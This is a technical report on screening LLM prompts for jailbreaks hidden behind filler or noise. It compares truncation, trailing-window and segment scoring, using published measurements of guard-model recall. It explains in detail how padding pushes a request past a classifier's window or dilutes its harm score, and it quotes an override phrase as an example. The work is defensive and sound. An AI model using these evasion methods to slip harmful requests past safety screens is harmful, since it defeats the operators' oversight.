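# Screening the end of a prompt for jailbreaks hidden after noise or filler

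## What an input screen does and why the end of a prompt matters

An input screen is a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches a language model and either lets it through or blocks it. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use these screens to stop requests for help with weapons, malware, fraud and similar harms. Because the screen is separate from the model, its operator can update it without retraining the model.

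Some users get a forbidden request past an input screen by putting it after pages of meaningless characters or innocent prose. A screen that scores the prompt as a whole may let the request through. One possible remedy is to score the end of the prompt separately. Whether that helps depends on how the screen scores text and where the request is in the prompt.

### From the user to the protected model

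The guard model is a classifier that checks each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the protected model, the language model that answers the user. Some operators also use a classifier to check the answer, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. This report covers screening the input.

Suppose an operator has forbidden recipes for plum jam, and a user types "Give me a recipe for plum jam." Plum jam stands in for whatever harmful request the operator worries about. The software first splits the sentence into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads. This sentence has about eight tokens.

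A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. According to Google's developer guide *Long context*, earlier models stopped at 8,000 tokens, later ones accepted 32,000 or 128,000, and Google's Gemini reached 1 million, roughly the length of eight English novels. Guard models tend to have much smaller windows. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its own guard model, puts the usual size at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, though *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), another compact guard model, accepts up to 40,960. A prompt can therefore fit into the protected model but be too long for the guard model, in which case the operator has to cut it or split it.

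Next the guard model produces a harm score. Many guard models are language models retrained for this job. Sharma and colleagues wrap the entire input in a template that describes the task, and train the model to output its classification as the next token. Before a language model picks a token, it assigns every candidate a number called a logit. Subtracting the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe" gives a margin *m*. If those are the only two candidates, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)), which can serve as the harm score. A margin of zero gives 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives about 0.88.

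The operator then compares the score with a threshold, and the screen blocks any prompt that scores at or above it. With a threshold of 0.7, the screen blocks a jam request that scores 0.88, while a question about pruning plum trees that scores 0.05 reaches the protected model, which answers it. The application can also send a doubtful prompt to a larger guard model or log it for a person to review.

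A screen can miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is 180 / 200, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 30 / 1,000, or 3%. Lowering the threshold can raise both figures but cannot reduce either, so neither means much without the other. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, a 3% false positive rate means 30,000 are wrongly blocked. Sharma and colleagues treat a low false positive rate as a requirement for using a screen. Their improved input and output classifiers together raised refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

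For a real guard model, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives a false positive rate of 4.3% for its smaller version, averaged over seven public test sets. The same model misses 9.5% of harmful prompts, which is a recall of 90.5%. Figures like these say little about long prompts. As Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, point out, developers train and evaluate guard models almost exclusively on short text. (Chen and colleagues report "unsafe recall", which is recall as defined here, and "safe recall", which is 100% minus the false positive rate.)

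### Jailbreaks, noise and filler

The jam request on its own is forbidden, but it isn't a jailbreak, which is a prompt that someone has constructed to get around the safeguards. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, catalogues many kinds of jailbreak, including requests written in cipher, split into innocent-looking pieces, or placed inside a story. The kind discussed here leaves the request in plain words and surrounds it with other text.

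That other text can be noise or filler. Noise is meaningless or repeated characters, such as the letter x three thousand times. Filler is readable, harmless text. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of language-model agents working with long inputs, includes an example of each. Its random padding is unconnected words and fragments in capitals, and its readable padding is a comic story about a visitor to New York who comes across pineapple pizza. Either could come before "Give me a recipe for plum jam."

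The padding can work in two ways. The first is dilution, where a guard model's harm score tends to fall as the harmful share of the prompt shrinks. Eight harmful tokens in a prompt of 4,000 make up 0.2% of the text. The second is truncation, where the software keeps only the part of the prompt that fits the guard model's window. If it keeps the beginning, an attacker needs just enough filler to push the request past the cut. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls this context stuffing.

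The route an attack has taken is not always clear. In a test by its developers, the guard model HiveTraceGuard-Pro labelled a prompt safe when a harmful request was placed under about 80,000 tokens of filler. The scoring code does not truncate, so the request was still in the input. But the input was about twice as long as the model's limit, and one trial cannot separate dilution from the effects of exceeding that limit.

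### Why look at the end

One reason to look at the end of a prompt is that people often paste in their material and then ask their question. The companies that sell language models encourage this. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users with inputs above 20,000 tokens to put long documents near the top, above the question and instructions. An older Anthropic page, *long context window tips*, said that putting the question at the end could improve the quality of responses by up to 30% in tests, though this is the company's own figure. The advice is easy to follow and has probably shaped many prompts.

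*From Prompts to Templates* (2025) provides some independent evidence that the end of a prompt matters. It studied the prompt templates that developers write for applications, which have blanks for software to fill in. About 60% of the blanks for a user's question fell in the last third of the template. Human raters also scored adherence to the task higher when the developer's instructions came after the pasted material instead of before it. The score rose from 3.72 to 4.63 out of 5 for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and from 4.26 to 4.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The user's question stayed at the end in both versions.

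In the same study, developers commonly put their own instruction first in their templates and put the blanks for pasted documents at either the beginning or the end. The templates came from open-source projects, so what people type into a chat window may look different. The end is a likely place for a request, but a screen that checked only the end would miss the request in many ordinary prompts.

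The end of a prompt also matters because of how a language model computes its answer. The model writes one token at a time, and it computes the first token from its internal state at the last position of the prompt. In the usual design, called causal, the state at each position can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the last position is the only one whose state can draw on the entire prompt.

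This is a better argument for reading the model's state at the end of the prompt than for scoring the last stretch of text. A request for a jam recipe on the first line can still produce a recipe after twenty pages of travel writing, because the state at the last position can include information from the first line.

Chat software adds markers around each message, so the last token a model receives is usually formatting, not the user's last word. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's input opens with the policy that defines a harmful request and closes with the message to judge and an instruction to judge it. Truncating this input from the right, the common default, removes the message and the instruction, while truncating from the left removes the policy. To score the end of a prompt, a programmer has to extract the end of the user's text before adding the guard model's own instructions.

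### Three designs that are easy to confuse

"Screening the end" can describe quite different machinery. Take a prompt of 10,000 tokens whose last eight are the jam request.

**End-only scoring** gives the guard model only a trailing window, the last *W* tokens of the prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt with *W* = 512, the guard model reads tokens 9,489 to 10,000, and the request makes up about 1.6% of its input instead of 0.08%. If the attacker moves the request to the top of the prompt, it falls outside the window. An operator can also score the whole prompt and block it if either score reaches its threshold.

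**Segment scoring** covers the whole prompt in segments, which the guard model scores separately. The stride is the number of tokens between the starts of successive segments. With segments of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 512, the example needs 19 segments, each overlapping the next by half. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a version in which one unsafe segment is enough to flag the entire prompt. Segment scoring covers the request wherever it appears, but the guard model has to run many times and never processes the full text in a single run.

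**Last-token reading** happens after the model has processed all 10,000 tokens. A probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the text, converts the state at the final position into a score. This can take very little arithmetic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard model that screens answers rather than prompts and uses the same kind of reading at every token of the answer. The state at each position is a list of 1,024 numbers, and one matrix multiplication reduces it to two scores, safe and unsafe.

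End-only scoring is easy to confuse with last-token reading because both involve the end of the prompt. End-only scoring limits the model to a trailing window of the prompt, whereas last-token reading only fixes the position where the model gives its verdict. As Chen and colleagues note, an ordinary guard model that reads the whole prompt also gives its verdict at the last position. But a model with access to the whole prompt can still fail to use it well. When Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six guard models, they found that attention from the last position to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew from about 250 words to 32,000.

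Little has been published on end-only scoring, and no study appears to test it in isolation on prompts. Hong and colleagues reviewed 272 papers and sorted detection methods by whether they examine the prompt, the answer or the model's internal state. None of their categories is defined by which part of the prompt the detector reads. Lenin and colleagues address the matter most directly, in a remark about long answers. They warn that scoring only the beginning lets an attacker hide harmful text after filler, and that scoring only the end lets the attacker hide it at the start, so they score a window at each end. They offer this as reasoning and report no measurement of either window alone.

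Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They took long texts containing a harmful passage and showed six guard models only that passage. Average recall rose from 47.8% with the full text to 70.2%. When they instead kept an equal amount of the surrounding harmless text, recall fell to 24.0%, so the gain did not come simply from a shorter input. This is encouraging for any screen that shortens a prompt before scoring it. But the researchers knew where the harmful passage was, and a trailing window captures it only if it is at the end.

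## How filler hides a request from a guard model

Filler can hide a request in two ways, truncation and dilution, which need different remedies. A longer window lets the guard model read text that the software would otherwise cut off, but it doesn't help when the model already reads the request and the surrounding text pulls the verdict towards "safe".

### Truncation

When a guard model's input is truncated, filler hides a request completely once it pushes the request past the cutoff. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small open classifier that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, such as "Ignore your previous instructions." Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger of its two versions, gives it a window of 512 tokens. Suppose an operator's software keeps only the first 512 tokens of each prompt. If an attacker puts 400 tokens of a travel diary before "Ignore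 your previous instructions," the classifier still reads that sentence. With 600 tokens of diary, it reads only diary and gives the prompt the score of a harmless text, and adding another 10,000 tokens would not change that score.

The attacker only needs to know roughly how long the classifier's window is, and developers publish that figure. Meta advises operators to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. If an operator skips this step, the screen works normally on short prompts but fails on long ones without warning.

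Commercial screening services have had the same problem. Model Armor is Google Cloud's paid service for checking prompts and responses. An early version of the *Model Armor overview* listed a 2,000-token limit for the jailbreak filter and warned that detection would be less accurate on anything longer "but no error is returned". A customer could not tell from the result whether the filter had checked the whole prompt.

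According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the company raised the limit to 10,000 tokens in July 2025 and began to report when a filter had skipped an overlong prompt. It raised the limit again in August 2026, to 65,536 tokens. If a prompt exceeds the limit and the filter finds nothing, the service now returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND".

This is an improvement, but the operator still has to decide what to do with a skipped prompt. Letting it through brings back the old failure, and blocking it turns away people with long, innocent documents. The limit is also only about 7% of the million tokens Google's Gemini can accept. According to Google Cloud's list of limits, the same service checks only the first 256 web addresses in a prompt for malicious ones, so an attacker can evade the check by putting 256 harmless addresses ahead of the bad one.

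### How much recall falls as the text grows

An operator can look up a truncation limit in the documentation but can only detect dilution by testing. Chen and colleagues measured dilution in the most detail. They took harmful and harmless samples from 17 public test sets and placed each one in text from English Wikipedia. To keep harmful material out of the filler, they first screened the Wikipedia passages with several guard models and dropped any passage that even one flagged.

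The texts came in eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768 (rounded below to 250 and 32,000). The sample appeared at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end, which made 30,400 texts in total. A guard model passed if its verdict on the long text matched the label of the short sample inside it. About 63% of the texts tested the screening of prompts and the rest tested the screening of answers. Most of the published averages combine the two.

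The researchers ran 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for 15 sets of results. Average recall fell from 73.1% at 250 words to 60.8% at 1,000, 43.8% at 4,000, 31.2% at 16,000 and 23.0% at 32,000. More than half of this 50-percentage-point loss occurred by 4,000 words, so an attacker doesn't need book-length text.

Individual guard models differed greatly. The table shows the percentage false positive rates of seven of them at the shortest and longest lengths.

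| Guard model | Recall, 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | False positives, 250 words | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 43.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.1 | 69.1 | 36.9 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
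| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 15.3 | 4.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |

WildGuard lost the most, 86 points, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard the least, 15 points. At 250 words the two had nearly the same recall, so a test on short text would not have shown the difference. ShieldGemma's recall and false positive rate both ended at zero, so it labelled every long text safe. PolyGuard held up fairly well, but that may be partly because it flags text so readily. At 250 words it flagged a third of the harmless samples.

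The average false positive rate rose by only 1.3 points between the shortest and longest texts, and Chen and colleagues conclude that long text mainly weakens the detection of harmful material. But the average combines two opposite trends. In 11 of the 15 sets of results, the false positive rate fell as the text grew, because the guard models classified more of everything as safe. It rose in the other four, which came from models that had begun to malfunction. At 32,000 words, the test software could not read 6.5% to 39.7% of these models' outputs as verdicts.

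The researchers counted each unreadable output as a wrong answer, so an unreadable output on a harmful sample counted as a miss. WildGuard had the highest rate of unreadable outputs, which makes it look worse in the table than it would in a system that blocks a prompt whenever the verdict is unreadable. But that system would also block many harmless long prompts.

### Is it the length or the filler?

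A guard model trained on short text might do badly on any 32,000-word text. To find out how much of the loss was due to length alone, Chen and colleagues made a second set of 8,800 texts with no filler. They repeated the harmful sample until it reached the required length, so the whole text was harmful.

| | Recall at 250 words | Recall at 32,000 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler around the sample | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
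| Harmful sample repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

These averages count each of the 13 models once, so the first row starts slightly higher than the average given earlier. Length alone reduced performance somewhat. The researchers suggest that some texts exceeded the guard models' context windows, and that the models did poorly at positions far beyond those in their training. But the loss was almost three times as large when the extra words were harmless.

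The 17.9 points may understate how much length alone reduces detection. The control repeats a 30-word request more than a thousand times to fill 32,000 words, which no ordinary prompt does, and the repetition itself may make a guard model more likely to flag the text. Even so, a guard model that catches two thirds of harmful texts at 32,000 words can clearly still work at that length, and harmless filler removes most of the detection that remains.

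The researchers express dilution as the needle share, after the needle in a haystack:

*s* = |*x*| / *L*

Here |*x*| is the number of words in the sample and *L* is the number of words in the whole text. "Give me a recipe for plum jam" has seven words, so it makes up 7 / 256, or 2.7%, of a 256-word text, 0.5% of a 1,400-word text, and about 0.02% of a 32,768-word text.

The guard models caught 73.7% of harmful samples that made up at least half of a prompt, but 31.7% of those that made up less than 0.5%. For answers, the figures were 83.5% and 33.6%. The jam request falls below 0.5% once the prompt passes 1,400 words, or about three pages, while a 100-word request does so past 20,000 words. Short requests are therefore the easiest to hide this way. However, texts with a very low harmful share also tend to be long, so these figures, unlike the repeated samples, don't separate the effect of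 share from the effect of length.

### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then examined six of the guard models internally to see where the signal was lost. These models use attention, which assigns each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the state at the current position. The weights add up to 1, so the more weight filler tokens receive, the less remains for the request.

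Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight tokens in the jam request gets 20 times the weight of a filler token, so the whole request weighs as much as 160 filler tokens. Among 160 filler tokens, the request gets 160 / (160 + 160), or half, of the attention. Among 16,000, it gets 160 / (160 + 16,000), or about 1%, even though each of its tokens still has 20 times the weight of a filler token.

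Real guard models do better than this. Their attention to the harmful words fell only three- to fivefold as the text grew 128 times longer, so they still picked out those words to some extent. The lost attention went to the filler, while the share on the fixed instructions around the text changed little. When the researchers repeated the harmful sample instead of adding filler, attention to harmful text was higher at 32,000 words than at 250.

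Attention consists of many parallel calculations, called heads, and most of them do little to find the harmful passage. The 5% of heads that attended to it most supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received, depending on the model. Largely the same heads did this in the ordinary language models from which the guard models were built. Guard training mostly strengthened heads that could already find a relevant passage, which may be why filler weakens this ability in guard models too.

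In all six models, the average margin of the "unsafe" logit over the "safe" logit on harmful samples shrank as filler accumulated. In several models, many samples ended up with a negative margin, meaning the "safe" logit was higher. If filler lowers a prompt's margin from 2 to −1, its harm score falls from 0.88 to 0.27, and a screen with a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. The margins did not fall this way when the harmful sample filled the whole text.

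Attention, margin and recall fell together, perhaps only because each falls as the text gets longer. The researchers therefore controlled for length across their 48 combinations of model and text length. Attention still correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin with recall at 0.83. They describe this as consistent with a causal chain but don't claim it proves one, since something other than length could still be affecting all three.

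Two interventions strengthen the case that filler causes guard models to miss harmful requests. In the test described earlier, showing the guard models only the harmful passage raised average recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. About 30% of harmful samples still went undetected without filler, so a screen that isolates the request perfectly can do no better than the guard model does on short text. In the second intervention, the guard models saw only harmless filler and still flagged 24% of the texts. Some of the recall in the other conditions may therefore come from false alarms that happened to fall on harmful samples.

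In the other intervention, the researchers multiplied the attention that a selected 5% of heads paid to the harmful passage. Multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. This is better evidence that attention affects the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the recall lost to filler. The researchers then built two remedies based on these findings, one of which scores the text in segments.

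### Is the end easier or harder?

In prompts, the guard models caught harmful samples more easily at either end of the text than in the middle. Chen and colleagues found a gap of 6.7 points between the two ends and the three middle positions in texts of 250 words, and 30.9 points in texts of 16,000. This is the "lost in the middle" pattern, in which language models make less use of material far from either end of a long input. The researchers suggest that guard models look for instructions at the beginning and end of a user's message. In answers, harmful samples were easiest to catch at the beginning at every length, and those at the end were no easier to catch than average.

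At 32,000 words, recall for prompts with the harmful sample in the last position dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%. This narrowed the gap between the ends and the middle but did not close it. The drop could have occurred because the window ran out before the last words of the text, or because the guard model malfunctioned at extreme lengths. It is unclear from the published results which explanation is correct.

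The pattern also depended on the guard model. NemotronReasoning-4B had the largest gap between the ends and the middle, 44 points at lengths of 8,000 and 16,000 words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard varied little with the sample's position. WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly everything at those lengths in every position.

These results weaken one argument for a separate check on the end of a prompt, because a scan of the whole prompt already does relatively well there, at least up to 16,000 words. A trailing window may still be worth adding because the scan missed close to half of the harmful prompts with the request at the end, and more than two thirds at the longest length. The window does nothing for requests in the middle, where recall was even lower.

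### Other filler and real attacks

Few people paste 30,000 words of unrelated Wikipedia articles into a chatbot. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guard models with three other kinds of filler: real chatbot conversations, computer code, and Chinese Wikipedia.

| Filler | Recall at 250 words | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% | 41.3 points |
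| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% | 34.7 points |
| Chinese text | 71.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% | 33.0 points |

Recall fell steeply with all three kinds of filler. Conversation hid the request best, which is a problem for screening chatbots because long chat histories are ordinary input for them. The ranking is less certain than the fall in recall, because the test works out to about 50 harmful samples for each length and kind of filler, too few to read much into small differences.

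The filler's topic also affected recall. Average recall was between 1.7 and 4.5 points higher when the researchers used Wikipedia passages on the same topic as the sample than when they used random passages. They suggest that related filler keeps the guard model sensitive to the risk, so a request would be slightly harder to spot in unrelated text. The tests used only readable filler. Noise, such as thousands of meaningless characters, could draw more or less of the model's attention than prose does.

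Nearly all of the evidence so far is synthetic, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A program inserted each sample into unrelated text, and nobody tried to make the result persuasive. However, the researchers also tested the six guard models on NINJA, a published jailbreak that places a harmful goal inside harmless text written by a language model. Those prompts averaged about 4,600 words, and average recall on them was 65.0%, ranging from 35.2% for NemotronGuardV2 to 92.5% for Qwen3Guard-Gen at its strict setting.

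The same six models averaged 53% with 4,000 words of Wikipedia as filler. The comparison is loose because the prompts vary in length and the Wikipedia figure includes answers. But it suggests that the synthetic test may overstate how well this attack hides a request, although the models still missed a third of these attacks.

Some independent evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examined how the verdicts of five guard models changed when between one and ten harmless documents were added to unsafe queries. Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of documents. Its "negative flip ratio", which measures how far changes in verdict go in the wrong direction, rose from 55.1% to 94.7%. For Llama Guard 3, it rose from 50.4% to 75.1%.

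Those percentages refer to changed verdicts, so they do not mean that Llama Guard 4 missed 95% of the unsafe queries. Adding documents had a modest effect overall, and three of the five models were largely unaffected. Ten documents are much less text than 32,000 words, and they are relevant to the query, which Chen and colleagues found makes filler slightly less effective at hiding a request. The researchers had to leave Llama Guard 2 out of the tests with eight or more documents because most of the prompts no longer fitted its window, so its prompts would have been truncated before dilution could build up much.

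### A test in which filler made little difference

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no dilution. The researchers had six systems judge whether prompts were harmful. Five were large general-purpose language models instructed to act as judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three models from the GLM family. The sixth was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for preset questions instead of writing text.

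The researchers padded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, placed before the request, after it, or on both sides. Only the version with filler on both sides went up to 16,000 tokens. The version with all the filler before the request, which is the most relevant to screening the end of a prompt, used 4,000.

In every condition, padding got at most 5% of previously flagged requests past the judge that had flagged them, and often none. Even the 5% may not be due to the filler. When Li and colleagues sent the language-model judges the same unpadded prompts again, between 4.8% and 8.6% of the verdicts changed, compared with 1% for Jev.

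This contradicts the results on smaller guard models less directly than it might seem. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest model that Chen and colleagues tested, lost only 5 points between 250 and 16,000 words, so filler of these lengths may have little effect on a capable model. Li and colleagues also used a single repeated paragraph as filler, which may be easier to disregard than thousands of words of varied prose. Llama Guard 3 appears in both papers and could have provided a direct comparison, but Li and colleagues did not include it in the padding test.

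Li and colleagues also call their result inconclusive because they had too few borderline requests to compare with blatant ones. A blatant request can lose much of its margin and still be over the threshold, whereas a borderline one has little margin to lose. Only 5 of the 79 requests that Jev blocked in their main test set were close to its threshold. They added a second group from another test set, hoping these would be closer, but on Jev and two of the GLM models the new requests were even further away. The test therefore shows that up to 16,000 tokens of repetitive filler rarely hides a blatant request from these six judges, but it doesn't show how the same filler would affect a borderline one.

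## Choosing which part of the prompt to score

When a prompt is too long for the guard model, or long enough for filler to make its verdict less reliable, the operator has to choose what the guard model reads. The operator can keep one part of the prompt and discard the rest, which takes the least compute, or cut the prompt into segments and score all of them.

### Five ways to cut a prompt

Let *n* be the number of tokens in the user's text and *W* the number the guard model can process at once. The guard model gives each piece of text a harm score *f*, and the whole prompt gets a score *S*. The screen blocks the prompt if *S* reaches the threshold.

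| Rule | Tokens the guard model reads | Score for the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First *W* tokens | 1 to *W* | *S* = *f*(first *W*) |
| Last *W* tokens | *n* − *W* + 1 to *n* | *S* = *f*(last *W*) |
| Both ends | The first *a* and the last *b*, where *a* + *b* = *W* | *S* = *f*(first *a* followed by last *b*) |
| Non-overlapping segments | All, in ⌈*n* / *W*⌉ segments | *S* = max *f*(segment) |
| Overlapping segments | All, in ⌈(*n* − *W*) / *d*⌉ + 1 segments | *S* = max *f*(segment) |

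Here *d* is the stride, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

Much software keeps the first *W* tokens by default, which works for prompts that open with the request. Keeping the last *W* tokens catches a question at the end of a long document. Either rule misses the request if enough filler pushes it outside the tokens that are kept.

Keeping both ends of the prompt covers the two most likely places for an instruction, but each end gets only part of the guard model's window. It also joins two passages that weren't adjacent, so a sentence may start on one topic and end on another. An operator can avoid this by scoring the two ends separately and taking the higher score, which requires running the guard model twice.

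Segment scoring takes the maximum score so that the screen blocks a prompt if any segment reaches the threshold. Averaging would again let filler dilute the harmful segment's score. Suppose a prompt has 20 segments, one scoring 0.9 and the other 19 scoring 0.02 each. The maximum is 0.9, but the average is 0.064, which is below any sensible threshold. The drawback of using the maximum is that every extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm.

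### Evidence from film reviews and news

End-only and two-ended truncation predate today's chatbots. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) compared them in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, using BERT, an early language model from Google that reads at most 512 tokens, including two special markers. They trained BERT on the first 510 tokens of each document, on the last 510, or on the first 128 and the last 382. They reasoned that the key information in an article is usually at the beginning and the end.

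| Text kept | Errors on film reviews | Errors on Chinese news |
|---|---|---|
| First 510 tokens | 5.63% | 2.58% |
| Last 510 tokens | 5.44% | 3.17% |
| First 128 and last 382 | 5.42% | 2.43% |

Keeping both ends did best on both sets, but on film reviews it made just five fewer errors in 25,000 reviews than keeping the last 510 tokens. Only about 13% of the reviews were longer than 512 tokens, so the choice of which part to keep didn't affect most of them. In the news set, 46% of articles were over that length, and keeping only the end did worst, with about 44 more errors in 6,000 articles than keeping both ends. This is probably because news stories put the main point first.

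The BERT result is a weak guide for a safety screen. It comes from classifying reviews as positive or negative and sorting news by topic, where almost any paragraph offers a clue. Reviewers also don't try to hide their opinions, whereas an attacker who knows that a screen keeps only the first 128 tokens and the last 382 can put the request between them, for example at token 1,000.

Sun and colleagues also cut documents into pieces and combined BERT's internal summaries of the pieces. Taking the maximum gave lower error rates than averaging, 5.71% against 5.89% on reviews and 2.47% against 2.83% on news. Neither method beat keeping both ends of the document, which again suggests that the middle of these documents added little, but the middle of a padded jailbreak may contain the only harmful sentence.

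### A 300-token request in a 10,000-token prompt

A guard model that reads 4,096 tokens at a time with a stride of 2,048 covers a 10,000-token prompt in four overlapping windows: tokens 1 to 4,096, 2,049 to 6,144, 4,097 to 8,192, and 6,145 to 10,000. Without overlap, it needs only three segments: 1 to 4,096, 4,097 to 8,192, and 8,193 to 10,000. Under the two-ended rule, the operator might keep the first 2,048 tokens and the last 2,048.

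The table shows which part of a 300-token request each rule passes to the guard model, for four positions of the request. In the last position, the request runs from token 3,947 to token 4,246, across the boundary between two segments.

| Rule | Start | Middle | End | Across a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,096 tokens | All | Nothing | Nothing | First half |
| Last 4,096 tokens | Nothing | Nothing | All | Nothing |
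| 2,048 from each end | All | Nothing | All | Nothing |
| Non-overlapping segments | All | All | All | Two separate halves |
| Overlapping segments | All | All | All | All |

None of the truncation rules shows the guard model a request in the middle, where a scan of the whole prompt also does worst.

Overlap guarantees that a request up to a certain length fits inside one window wherever it begins. Take the last window that starts at or before the request. The next window starts *d* tokens later, so the request begins at most *d* − 1 tokens into this one. That leaves room for at least

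*W* − (*d* − 1) = *W* − *d* + 1

tokens. In the example this is 4,096 − 2,048 + 1, or 2,049 tokens. One token more can be too many. A passage of 2,050 tokens that starts at token 2,048 ends at token 4,097, just past the first window, and the second window starts at 2,049, just too late. The last window needs no such margin because it runs to the end of the prompt.

Without overlap, *d* equals *W* and the guarantee covers only a single token. Shorter segments split requests more often. A 300-token request that starts at a random position crosses a boundary about 7% of the time with 4,096-token segments and 58% of the time with 512-token segments. For the eight-token jam request and 512-token segments, the figure is 1.4%. To fit every request of up to *m* tokens in one window, an operator needs a stride of at most *W* − *m* + 1, which is 213 for a 512-token window and 300-token requests.

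Cutting a prompt into segments from the beginning can split a request at the end. For example, if a program cuts 8,200 tokens into segments of 4,096, the last segment contains only eight tokens, and most of a 300-token request at the end falls in the segment before it. Cutting backwards from the end avoids this, because the last 4,096 tokens form a full segment and any short leftover is at the start of the prompt.

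### The case against truncation

In *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware AI argues that a screen should not truncate the prompt. Cutting the start discards earlier context, cutting the end discards the most recent text, and an attacker can exploit either gap. The company also considers summarising a long prompt before scoring it, but objects that the summary could leave out the dangerous detail.

It proposes overlapping windows instead, with a stride of half the window as a reasonable setting. A larger stride means fewer runs of the guard model and less overlap. The stride is a setting in the surrounding software, so the operator can change it later without retraining the model. With overlapping windows, an attacker has to write a request that looks harmless within every window, for instance by spreading it across the prompt.

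The argument against truncation is sound because the guard model cannot detect a jailbreak in text it never reads. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues for windows but does not measure how much they improve recall. The 10,000-token example above comes from the paper's estimate of the compute required, which is about four runs instead of one. The developers trained the model on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so a 4,096-token window would be more than three times as long as any training input.

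A window of that size also does little about dilution. Wide windows solve truncation, but reducing dilution requires a shorter window. The 300-token request makes up 3% of the full prompt and about 7% of a 4,096-token window. That window holds roughly 3,000 words of English, and the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested already missed about half of the harmful samples at such lengths.

Astroware AI intends the sliding window mainly for background monitoring. In its design, the guard model checks a single window before the protected model answers and scans the full prompt separately. The slower scan can reveal an attack and help the operator ban an account or improve the screen, but the protected model may have answered by then. An operator who wants to stop the request has to wait until the guard model has checked every window.

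### How short a segment should be

Chen and colleagues provide the measurements missing from the case for sliding windows. Their "chunked detection" requires no retraining. It cuts the text into non-overlapping segments of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, runs the guard model on each, and flags the whole text if the model flags any segment.

They measured the results with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

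F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard model that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, which lowers its F1. The table gives the average F1 of six guard models on harmful and harmless samples placed in Wikipedia filler.

| Text scored | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 82.7 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| 64-word segments | 81.5 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
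| 128-word segments | 81.9 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 77.4 |
| 256-word segments | 81.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| 512-word segments | 81.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.5 |

Using segments recovered most of the score lost to filler. At 32,768 words, each of the four segment sizes nearly doubled the score, but at 256 words none improved it.

Segment size mattered surprisingly little. A 512-word segment holds all of a 256-word text, yet the score with 512-word segments was a point lower than the score for the whole text, so something other than the cutting must account for that point. Differences of about a point between segment sizes are therefore not worth acting on. An operator could choose 256 or 512 words over 64 to have fewer segments to run.

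The results also suggest that splitting a request across a boundary does less damage than expected from the prompt and segment lengths, since half of a harmful request is often harmful enough to flag. The test sets that supplied the harmful prompts had average lengths of 8 to 182 words, so the 64-word segments must have cut through many samples. Even so, performance with those segments was at most about two points below that of the best size.

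These are the closest published figures to what a trailing window might achieve. When the request is at the end, a 256-word trailing window contains much the same text as the last segment. But the published scores combine all positions and segments, so they don't show how much the last segment would catch by itself.

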